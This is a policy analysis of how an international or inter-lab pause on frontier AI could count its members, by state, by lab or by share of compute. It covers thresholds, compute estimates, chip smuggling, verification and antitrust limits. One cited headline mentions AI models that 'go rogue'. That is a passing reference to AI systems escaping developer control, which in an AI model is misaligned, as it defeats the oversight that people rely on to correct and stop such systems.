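Neither rule can bind a state that hasn't joined. But under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, only members could own or run AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. A small state that stayed out could therefore lose access to these chips even if it had no influence over when the pause began.

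### How a small state can gain weight

If drafters credit chips to the country where they are located, a small state can raise its share by hosting data centres. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) shows a model of a data centre that is being built in Abu Dhabi for Stargate, the data-centre programme of OpenAI and its partners. The site has a planned capacity of one gigawatt. Filled with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, it would hold about 1.2 million H100e, or 6 per cent of all the chips sold by the end of 2025. The United Arab Emirates would then have a larger share than China has when chips are credited to their owners' countries. If the world's stock tripled before the site was full, the site's share would be only 2 per cent.

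A host government has some power over these chips because it can close the site or cut off its electricity. But the chips are American, and the US government could refuse to license replacements. Developers could also shift compute share from one state to another by renting chips elsewhere.

States could also combine their chips. Uppsala University (2026) suggests that mid-sized economies pool compute, energy, talent and data as an alternative to depending on foreign AI or risking falling behind. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) estimates that such a partnership could probably produce frontier models within a few years, though keeping up would take much more investment. However, Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers cannot match the United States or China across the whole range of AI technology.

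Even a very large pool of states would gain little blocking power. Measured by ownership, all the states other than the United States and China together hold at most 17 per cent of the world's compute. They could not block a pause with an 80 per cent threshold, but they could block one with an 85 per cent threshold if they held the full 17 per cent.

Supplying chip equipment gives a state more leverage. Chatham House advises middle powers with suitable industries to become indispensable in one part of the supply chain. The Netherlands already is, through ASML, but its position would count towards a threshold only if the drafters measured chip equipment supply.

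### Twenty governments and no frontier lab

In September 2026, the leaders of Norway and Finland launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They called for mandatory testing before companies deploy models, and asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign the statement, which is not binding (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*).

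If the call had been a pause agreement that needed 20 states, it would have taken effect immediately but stopped none of the seven labs on the researchers' list, because none is headquartered in a signatory country. Canada would have had to restrain Cohere while OpenAI kept training. Moldova, which has no comparable developer, would have given up almost nothing.

Its signatures also show how hard it can be to count states:

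| What counts as one | Total |
|---|---|
| Each signature | 22 |
| Each country (Finland's president and prime minister both signed) | 20 |
| Each country, with the EU and its eight signatory members as one | 13 |
| Each country, with the European Commission president signing for all 27 EU members | 39 |

A treaty among such states might still affect companies elsewhere. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes a binding agreement that does not need the superpowers' cooperation at first. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) reports that more than 30 leaders had backed the Norwegian and Finnish call by late October. It also summarises an argument by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, who want middle powers to open their combined markets only to AI companies that accept testing and independent audits.

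Threatening to cut off market access works better for imposing safety tests than for imposing a pause. A company can test a model to keep its European customers, but one that expects to gain a great deal from its next model might give up those customers and keep training. States that control something developers need for training, such as chipmaking machines, would have more leverage.

### What governments have asked for

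Few governments outside the United States and China have said how a pause should count its members. Their statements concern their place in AI agreements generally. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN framework convention on AI safeguards in September 2026. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* reports that he wanted every state to have a meaningful stake, not only those with the best models, the most money or the most weapons. He also said it was too late to call for a halt, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake for companies. CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* reports that he preferred the UN because it is the only top-level institution with universal membership.

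In *Statement by Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan at the UN*, Balakrishnan (2025) called Singapore "a tiny city state" and asked for early and inclusive talks on AI. The same week, he criticized the "cynical use of vetoes" by the Security Council's permanent members, according to Ada Derana's *Singapore urges UN to curb Security Council vetoes* (2025). He was not talking about AI, but a government with that view would probably dislike a rule that named two powers and gave each a veto. Singapore has had more success with rules that count countries. One of its diplomats presided over the negotiations for the High Seas Treaty, which needed 60 ratifications and reached that number the same month, according to Asia News Network's *Weakening of UN would be dire for small states like Singapore*.

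India did not sign the Norwegian and Finnish call. The Tribune commentary *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* says India has consistently argued that governance must not freeze the gap in capabilities. That is a serious objection to a pause, which would stop India's developers while they are far behind American ones. The call's signatories ask for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries", and for every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.

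The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that dialogue on AI must not drift towards global governance, while China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for a framework based on consensus and criticised "exclusive small circles" in technology. But consensus among all states is slow. In The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, a commentator notes that UN experts on cyber security first met in 2004 and took until 2015 to agree on 11 voluntary norms.

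### Other rights in place of a veto

Giving a small state a veto would do little to make a pause safer, because the state has no frontier training to stop. It would also add one more government that could hold out. Drafters could instead offer small states a role in running the agreement and a guaranteed share of its benefits.

In MIRI's draft, an Executive Council, initially the United States and China, decides by consensus. The council may invite other member states to its debates and give them sensitive information, but they would have no vote. Only council members pay for the regular budget. MIRI compares this council to the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but that board has 35 members, many of them elected to balance the world's regions. An AI council could reserve seats in the same way.

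Small states would have good reason to want those seats. Under the draft, any training run above 10²² FLOP needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. Sixteen H100s could reach that level in about a week, so a university in Nairobi could need permission from two foreign governments for a fairly modest project. The agreement's technical body could grant exceptions, such as for medical technology, but either country could veto them.

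The leading powers would give up little by offering small states access to compute. A reserve of one per cent of the chips sold by the end of 2025 would hold about 200,000 H100e. ICT4Peace's *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (2026) counts 118 countries that belong to none of the major international AI governance initiatives. Divided equally among them, the reserve would give each about 1,700 H100e, more than 100 times what the draft lets anyone keep outside a monitored facility. But the council could later take the compute away, so small states would need a clause that prevented anyone from reducing their access without their consent.

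ICT4Peace would avoid much of the problem by limiting binding global rules to where they are needed, as governments did for certain banks after the 2008 financial crisis. If a pause restricted only the largest training runs, most states would give up nothing by joining and would have a weaker claim to a say in it. Their claim would grow stronger as the limit was lowered to cover smaller runs.

### A list that can go out of date

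New companies raise a similar question for agreements between developers. In July 2023, seven companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI, which Elon Musk had announced nine days earlier, was not among them. In March 2024, Microsoft hired Inflection's chief executive and most of its staff, and Inflection stopped competing at the frontier.

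If those seven companies had been the fixed roster for a pause, the list would soon have included a company that no longer belonged and left out one that did. Inflection's signature would still have counted as much as OpenAI's, and Inflection would have had a veto if the rule required all seven to agree. xAI, which was not on the list, would have been free to train Grok 4, the largest training run known to Epoch AI in mid-2026.

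A test can update the roster without a new negotiation. Drafters could borrow one from existing laws and bills:

- **European Union.** The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The Commission can change the threshold or add models below it.
- **California.** SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Its strictest duties apply to those whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.
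- **Illinois.** SB 315 is a separate state measure on frontier AI, so American law may not offer a single definition to borrow.
- **US Congress.** Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July 2026, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026). It covers companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from an AI system whose development used more than $100 million of compute at US cloud prices.

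The $100 million figure has no fixed equivalent in FLOP. If renting an H100 cost $2 an hour, $100 million would buy 50 million hours, enough for about 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP at full speed or 6 × 10²⁵ at a third of that speed. If the price halved, both FLOP figures would double, so fewer models would qualify. The table applies the compute tests to four models whose training compute Epoch AI has estimated.

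| Compute test | Grok 4 | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | over | over | under |
| SB 53 | over | under | under |
| AI Kill Switch Act, at $2 an hour | over | depends on chip efficiency | under |

OpenAI would still count under SB 53 if any of its other models had passed 10²⁶ FLOP. DeepSeek and Moonshot would need bigger models to qualify, although both are within months of the frontier. A headcount based on any of these tests could therefore leave out the companies most likely to catch up during a pause.

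The companies covered by the Kill Switch Act would also be an odd group to count for a pause. The Act covers companies that sell access to a system containing someone else's model, so Microsoft could count because it runs OpenAI's models, even if it had no frontier training of its own to stop. A developer that trained a powerful model but sold no access to it would not count. An interviewee told TechTarget that few companies would reach the revenue threshold.

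Whoever updates the test for who counts also changes the balance of power. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* explains that the bill would have the Secretary of Homeland Security revise its definitions every year. China would hardly accept an American official deciding who counts under a treaty. The required number of signatures would also have to rise whenever an update added to the roster.

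### When would each rule have counted xAI?

xAI went from its founding in 2023 to about 10 per cent of the five labs' compute by the end of 2025. The table shows when it would have started to count if each rule had been in use throughout.

| Rule | When xAI would first have counted |
|---|---|
| Roster fixed in July 2023 from the White House list | Never, unless the parties amended the list |
| 10²⁵ FLOP, as in the EU AI Act | By August 2024, when it released Grok 2 (roughly 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP by outside estimates) |
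| 10²⁶ FLOP, as in SB 53 | By February 2025, when it released Grok 3 (several times 10²⁶) |
| AI Kill Switch Act | From the January after its AI systems first earned $500 million in a year |
| Share rule with an updated base | From its first chips, with a weight that grew as it bought more |

SB 53's revenue condition would have made no difference, because it counts the revenue of affiliates, including companies under common control. Musk also controlled SpaceX, which already earned billions of dollars a year. The Kill Switch Act counts affiliates' revenue too, but only what they earn from the AI system. That figure would be open to dispute, since the social network X includes Grok in its paid subscriptions.

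xAI had almost as much compute as Anthropic by the end of 2024, about 17 months after Musk announced it. A revenue test that waits for the end of a calendar year could miss much of a rise that fast. A share rule would have noticed xAI sooner, but even at the end of 2025 the company couldn't have blocked a pause with an 80 per cent threshold.

### Splitting and merging

Companies can change a headcount of signatories by reorganising, even if nobody buys or sells a chip. The rules would treat a merger of Meta and SpaceXAI, or a split of OpenAI into two equal companies, as follows.

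| Change | Any four developers | 80 per cent of compute |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Four of five | OpenAI and Google DeepMind have vetoes |
| Meta and SpaceXAI merge | All four must sign | The merged company also has a veto, with 26.3 per cent |
| OpenAI splits in two | Four of six | Neither half has a veto alone, with 14.2 per cent each |

After the split, the two halves of OpenAI could start a pause with Meta and SpaceXAI under the headcount rule, with 54.7 per cent of the compute between them. Under a share rule, the split would not change their combined total. But a merger can still matter under a share rule, because two companies that had no veto can gain one by merging.

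The usual answer to splitting is to count companies under common control as one. Drafters could do this by using the Kill Switch Act's definition of an affiliate and giving each corporate group a single signature. Google and Anthropic would still count as two, because Google owns part of Anthropic without controlling it. A rival started by people who leave a company would also count separately, as with Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI. A list of names would need a clause to cover successors, since xAI now belongs to SpaceX and has a new name.

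### An entrant that arrives after the pause begins

If a pause started under the 80 per cent rule with every American lab except Anthropic, the members would have 80.6 per cent of the compute. A newcomer could bring the members' share just below 80 per cent by buying 45,000 H100e, which would cost between $1.1 billion and $1.4 billion at 2024 prices for H100s. Anthropic could do the same by slightly expanding its own fleet.

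If the pause lapsed whenever members' share of compute fell below the threshold, any rich outsider could end it by buying enough chips, and a member that regretted signing might help the outsider. Members could respond by buying more chips too, but the pause would then encourage everyone to build up the capacity to race when it ended.

A headcount fixed at four would not have this problem, but one set at 80 per cent of the roster would, because when a newcomer raises the roster from five to six, four members fall from 80 to 67 per cent of it.

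The simplest fix is to check the threshold only once, when the pause begins, as the Paris Agreement does. A newcomer then couldn't end the pause, but the pause could continue long after its members had stopped making up most of the frontier. A middle course would be to keep checking the threshold and have members meet if they fall below it. They could have six months to recruit the newcomer or agree to go on without it, and the pause would lapse only if they did neither.

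Governments could also stop the newcomer from getting chips. Under MIRI's draft, non-members would get no chips, and members would have to report their chip clusters every 90 days. Members would also have to give 14 days' notice of any transfer and wait for approval. These controls depend on Taiwan, the main manufacturer, which might not be able to sign a treaty that China has joined. MIRI suggests that Taiwan could declare itself bound and accept inspections without signing, as it does for the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

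An agreement between states would cover most new companies automatically. If the United States had joined a pause in 2022, its laws could have bound xAI from its founding, whichever way the treaty counted members. The agreement would not cover new companies in states that had not joined, and a company that wanted to avoid the pause would have a reason to move to one of those states.

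## Which count is easier to verify?

Before a pause can begin, its parties must agree that enough others have joined. After it begins, they must be able to tell whether members have stopped training. Developers tend to worry more about compliance. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Anthropic as expecting to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier did so "in a verifiable manner". But members don't have to pause until all parties accept that the participation threshold has been met.

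In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke notes that a treaty condition can be clearly defined and still be hard to prove with evidence that every signatory trusts. He was writing about conditions for loosening an agreement, but conditions for starting one can have the same problem. "Four of the five labs have signed" and "labs with 80 per cent of the compute have signed" are equally clear, but anyone can prove the first, while the second currently rests on estimates.

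### What a signature leaves open

A signature is public and has a date, and one official register would prevent discrepancies like those between the two Paris call lists. It is harder to check whether the roster is complete and whether each signatory signed on behalf of its whole corporate group.

Inspectors can verify a fixed headcount without a complete list of labs. If the rule requires any four labs to sign, four signatures meet the threshold however many other labs exist. The danger is that an unlisted developer keeps training, but it would be hard to hide because frontier development takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Inspectors would only have to detect that developer, whereas a share rule would require them to measure its compute.

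A roster based on existing data could still be incomplete. One copied from Epoch AI's table would omit Alibaba and DeepSeek, largely because Epoch's researchers know the American industry better.

Affiliates are harder to check. Google DeepMind's signature would not stop another part of Google from training a model, so the agreement would need the parent company's signature. Listed companies in the United States name their significant subsidiaries in their annual reports, but private companies can be much more opaque. Megaspeed is reportedly the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, describes a network of owners behind it and says some of them may have ties to China. If a Chinese developer signed a pause, inspectors would need to know whether its signature covered companies of this kind.

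Some ownership questions matter only when counting by compute share. Outside investors own part of some of SpaceXAI's data centres and will own part of Hyperion, a large site that Meta is building. This doesn't affect a count of signatories, because the investors don't train models, but a count of compute by owner would have to divide the chips between the companies and the investors.

### What investigators can see of a share

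Investigators could draw on six kinds of evidence to measure a share of compute. Each has a different gap.

| Evidence | What investigators can learn from it | What they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers' revenue | Roughly how many chips customers have bought | Who uses them |
| Company filings | How much a company spends, or how much its largest customers buy | How a company divides its chips between uses |
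| Power capacity | The approximate size of a fleet | Which chips draw the power |
| Customs records | Which countries chips went to | Where smuggled chips went |
| A chip registry, so far only proposed | The owner and location of every registered chip | Anything about unregistered chips |
| Site inspections | How many chips are present | What stands at undeclared sites |

Revenue is the best evidence for the total, though it is imprecise. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia doesn't consistently report its sales by chip model. Nvidia also records revenue when it delivers chips to its immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, so the final owner may receive them later. Epoch AI's headline figures leave out chips that Nvidia has made but not yet sold.

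Company filings sometimes put an upper limit on how much compute an unnamed customer could be using. CoreWeave had revenue of about $2 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Two customers accounted for 45 and 20 per cent of it, and no other accounted for more than 10 per cent. Epoch AI takes the two to be Microsoft and OpenAI. If so, Meta was paying CoreWeave at most about $800 million a year. It had agreed to rent about $2.3 billion of compute a year, so it was using at most about a third of what it had ordered.

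A lab's power capacity depends on what is counted. OpenAI is the only one of the five labs that has disclosed its capacity over time, and its 1.9 gigawatts could mean the power of the computing equipment or of whole sites, including cooling. Epoch AI gives a 90 per cent chance that it means the equipment. If it means whole sites, OpenAI had just over 1 million H100e at the end of 2025 instead of 1.74 million. That would be less than the 1.1 million or so it needs for a veto under an 80 per cent rule, with the other labs at their medians. Drafters could remove this doubt by defining power capacity in the agreement.

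Customs records help show where chips are, unlike ownership figures. Epoch AI estimates from these records that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. By ownership, the American share is at least 78 per cent and the Chinese share just over 5 per cent. Under a rule requiring 75 per cent of the world's compute, the United States could start a pause alone if drafters counted chips by owner, but would need a partner if they counted by location.

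Two countries' customs records of the same trade can also differ. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling.

Inspections can also contradict the paperwork. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. Epoch AI estimates the difference at about 111,000 H100 equivalents. Such an inventory can show that chips are missing, but not where they went.

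### How a guess about Google decides a veto

None of this evidence shows how Google and Meta divide their chips between their frontier labs and their other businesses. Under an 80 per cent rule for the five labs, a lab has a veto if it uses more than 20 per cent of their combined compute. The table sets each lab's compute in turn to the bottom and top of Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval, with the others at their medians. The last column is a rough calculation that assumes the errors are independent and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by any given factor.

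| Lab | Share at the bottom | Share at the median | Share at the top | Chance of a veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 22.2% | 28.4% | 33.3% | about 97% |
| Google DeepMind | 18.2% | 25.8% | 35.9% | about 85% |
| Anthropic | 14.6% | 19.4% | 25.8% | about 40% |
| Meta | 10.6% | 16.3% | 24.2% | about 20% |
| SpaceXAI | 9.1% | 10.0% | 11.3% | close to 0 |

If DeepMind is at the bottom of its interval, Anthropic has 21.4 per cent and takes over the veto. The five companies' power to block a pause would therefore depend on which estimate the parties accepted, even if their fleets stayed the same.

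DeepMind keeps its veto if it uses more than about 1.14 million H100e, a third of the chips Epoch AI thinks Google had running. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind's actual share is between 32 and 67 per cent, so DeepMind would lose its veto only near the bottom of that range.

Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported spending $16.76 billion in 2025 on a category that consists mainly of shared AI research. That is roughly 90 per cent of what OpenAI spent on research and development. Epoch AI treats this as weak evidence that DeepMind used around 1 million H100e for research, not counting the chips that run its models for consumers. This favours the view that DeepMind would have a veto, but the category also includes legal and philanthropic costs, and Epoch AI had to guess how much of the spending went on compute.

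Whether Anthropic could block a pause depends on an even smaller difference. Epoch AI's central estimate of its power capacity is 1.38 gigawatts, and it would have a veto at about 1.43 gigawatts. The main evidence would be the 1.4 gigawatts in OpenAI's memo, a competitor's rounded figure that can't distinguish between the two.

Evidence from data centers covers only part of Anthropic's computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that an Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025. Another 200,000 were at an Amazon site in Mississippi that Anthropic probably also uses. The two sites account for a little over half of the 1.19 million H100e that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic had in total.

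Epoch AI also counts chips that run a lab's models on other companies' cloud services for Anthropic but not for OpenAI. These chips make up about 10 per cent of the compute it credits to Anthropic. If drafters excluded them for both labs, Anthropic's share would fall from 19.4 to 17.8 per cent. If they included them for both, using Epoch AI's high estimate of a quarter of OpenAI's fleet, Anthropic's share would be 18.1 per cent. Either rule would make a veto for Anthropic less likely.

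If Epoch AI had overestimated every lab's compute by a tenth, the labs' shares would not change. Epoch AI gives a related warning that, in its ownership figures, two companies' intervals can overlap partly because both include the same uncertainty about Nvidia's total sales. But the largest uncertainties here are DeepMind's part of Google's fleet, the Meta lab's part of Meta's fleet and Anthropic's power capacity. Each is specific to one company, so they would not cancel out in the shares.

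### Choosing a threshold that survives the errors

Drafters could choose a percentage far from the share of any coalition likely to form. If they care mainly about who has a veto, some percentages settle that despite the uncertainty in the estimates. At 60 per cent, a lab needs more than 40 per cent of the compute for a veto, and DeepMind has only 35.9 per cent even at the top of its interval, so drafters can be confident that no lab has one. At 95 per cent, a lab needs more than 5 per cent, and SpaceXAI has 9.1 per cent even at the bottom of its interval, so drafters can be confident that every lab has a veto.

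It is harder to be sure which coalitions can start a pause. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta together have 61.5 per cent of the compute at the medians, enough to meet a 60 per cent threshold, but only 57.5 per cent if DeepMind is at the bottom of its interval. The five labs can form 16 groups with more than half the compute, and the shares of these groups lie close together. Excluding the group of all five, the widest gap between neighbouring shares is from 74.2 to 80.6 per cent.

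A threshold of 77.4 per cent, in the middle of that gap, would have the same sufficient coalitions as 80 per cent on the median figures, but the nearest coalition would be 3.2 points away instead of 0.6. Anthropic's compute would have to be 21 per cent above its median to give it a veto, compared with 4 per cent under the 80 per cent rule. But DeepMind would lose its veto if its true figure were 16 per cent below the median, rather than the 28 per cent needed under the 80 per cent rule.

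This remedy also takes away much of the drafters' freedom. They would choose the percentage for ease of measurement, when it is supposed to limit how much compute can stay outside the pause. The percentage might not stay safe for long either, because the gaps move whenever a lab buys or rents chips. The only threshold that has a wide margin and requires all five labs to sign is near 95 per cent. Requiring five signatories would have the same effect without the need to measure compute.

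### Agreeing on the figures in advance

Another remedy is to record each party's declared compute in a fixed table, as the Paris Agreement's drafters did with reported emissions. Nobody could then dispute whether the threshold had been met, but the table would soon be out of date. OpenAI, for example, has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI.

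Drafters would also have to freeze both the members' holdings and the world total. Suppose they fixed the total at 20 million H100e but let members' holdings change. Members with 4 million would start at 20 per cent. If every fleet in the world then tripled, the members would have 12 million and appear to hold 60 per cent, although their actual share would still be 20 per cent.

If labs declared their own compute, some would also have a reason to exaggerate it. Anthropic could gain a veto by declaring 4 per cent more compute than Epoch AI's median. A lab that wanted the pause to start quickly might instead declare less than it had, so that the others could reach the threshold without it.

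If chip suppliers also had to report, inspectors could check a lab's declared rentals against its suppliers' declarations. For example, Anthropic's figure should match what Amazon, Google and its other suppliers declare as leased to Anthropic. DeepMind and Meta's lab mostly use chips their parent companies own, so no outside supplier could confirm their figures. Google could also change DeepMind's true figure by reassigning chips from another division shortly before the date of the table.

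### Chips that nobody has counted

Members can open their data centres to prove how much compute they hold. Outsiders have no duty to do so, yet the members' share of the world's compute also depends on outsiders' chips. If members have 12 million H100e and outsiders are known to have 4 million, the members appear to hold 75 per cent. If outsiders have another million that nobody has found, the members' true share is 70.6 per cent, and a pause with a 75 per cent threshold would begin too early.

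China is the largest gap in the data on computing capacity. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), using Epoch AI's data, treat the figures for Chinese capacity as lower bounds because the data cover only systems that researchers could verify. They left China out of their chart of planned AI clusters because they had too little information.

Bookkeeping errors can matter just as much. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from a category for all other owners, which had inflated the world total by about a million H100e, or 5 per cent, to about 21 million. For members with 12 million H100e, the correction would have raised their share from 57 to 60 per cent, enough to meet a 60 per cent threshold.

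Nvidia's revenue already includes the chips that smugglers later take to China, so the world total includes them but under the wrong owner. This matters most when the participants being counted are states. Chips bought by a company in Malaysia or Singapore would add to that country's share even if they were running in Shenzhen.

Epoch AI's median of 660,000 smuggled H100e depends on a guess about what share of smuggling is detected. Indictments and press investigations describe almost 300,000 H100e. The total would be about 375,000 if investigators had found 80 per cent of all diverted chips, and 3 million if they had found 10 per cent. These totals are not adjusted for false allegations or for chips that never reached China. Epoch AI uses a central detection rate of about 25 per cent, informed by evidence on tax evasion and corporate fraud.

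C4ADS, which studied six months of government records, also thinks its findings almost certainly understate the number of diverted chips, because it counted only those that the documents and trade data mention explicitly.

### Monitoring before the pause

A full register of chips would answer many of these questions. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global registry, a record of each chip's successive owners, identity checks on buyers and checks on a chip's location after its sale. It also proposes limits built into the chips, but accepts that many of these are not ready for use. Checking a participation threshold would need only the tracking tools, because it requires knowing who has the chips, not what they are computing.

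In 2026 those tools were still mostly proposals, including the location checks in the Chip Security Act. The best public figures for the leading labs' compute were Epoch AI's estimates.

The MIRI draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, contains the most detailed plan for filling the gap. Intelligence and police agencies in the member countries would look for existing chips. They would use supply-chain records, compulsory reports, electricity monitoring, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, in which inspectors demand to see a site they suspect. New chips would be easier to follow because few companies make them. Members would then move the chips into monitored facilities, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access.

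All of that work begins once the agreement exists, but a share rule might require much of it earlier, to establish that the agreement can take effect. Governments would probably not let foreign inspectors into their data centres to check whether a treaty that might never bind anyone had reached 80 per cent. The MIRI draft avoids this problem because it does not depend on a percentage.

Drafters could require each state to register its chips as soon as it joined, but delay the pause until the registry showed a large enough share of compute. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is a partial precedent, since its monitoring network operates although the treaty is not in force. But that network can detect a large explosion from outside the country responsible, whereas counting chips requires cooperation from whoever has them. The registry would therefore contain little information about states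 that had not joined, and the total used to calculate shares would still include estimates.

### Who may lawfully see the figures

Developers that wanted to apply a share rule among themselves would have to reveal their capacity to someone, and US antitrust law limits how they could do this. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms, but condemn some kinds outright, including agreements to restrict output. Felstead argues that a court could condemn a coordinated pause outright on this basis.

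A headcount rule carries the same antitrust risk, because a promise to stop training once three rivals have promised the same is still an agreement between competitors. Courts might not accept safety as a defence. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding on the ground that price competition endangered the public. Companies that lose such cases can owe three times the damage they caused, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials choose not to.

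A share rule also requires an exchange of sensitive data. Courts usually weigh the benefits and harms of such exchanges instead of condemning them outright, but detailed and recent figures are riskier than old averages. From the 1990s until 2023, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had a rule of thumb for surveys of prices and costs in health care, and companies in other industries often followed it. A third party had to run the survey, using data more than three months old. At least five companies had to contribute to each published figure, and none could account for more than 25 per cent of it.

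The five labs would exactly meet the minimum number, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind would both exceed 25 per cent. Data three months old would also be a poor guide, since a fleet that quadruples in a year grows by about 41 per cent in that time. The agencies have withdrawn that guidance, and in 2026 they opened a joint inquiry into new guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Several respondents have asked them to protect cooperation on safety.

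A shared auditor would be safer than a direct exchange. Felstead considers a pause more defensible if each lab contracts separately with the same auditor, though he adds that one lab's obligations would still depend on another's results. The auditor could collect every lab's capacity in confidence and announce only whether the threshold had been met. Competitors would still learn a little, because if the answer changed from no to yes when Meta signed, they could work out a minimum for Meta's fleet from what they already knew about the others.

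A lab can also publish its own capacity without an agreement with its rivals, as OpenAI has done. This carries much less antitrust risk, since a Section 1 case requires an agreement. But a share rule needs figures from every lab on the roster, and a lab that didn't want its compute counted could withhold its figures.

The safest collector of compute data is a government acting under a statute. Felstead argues that if Congress required developers to stop at a stated capability, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. The same reasoning would apply to a law that required developers and cloud companies to report their chips to a federal agency. That law would cover OpenAI, Google and the companies that rent chips to them, but it could not make Alibaba or DeepSeek report the chips they run in China. Any compute share that included those two companies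 would still depend on estimates unless China passed a matching law.
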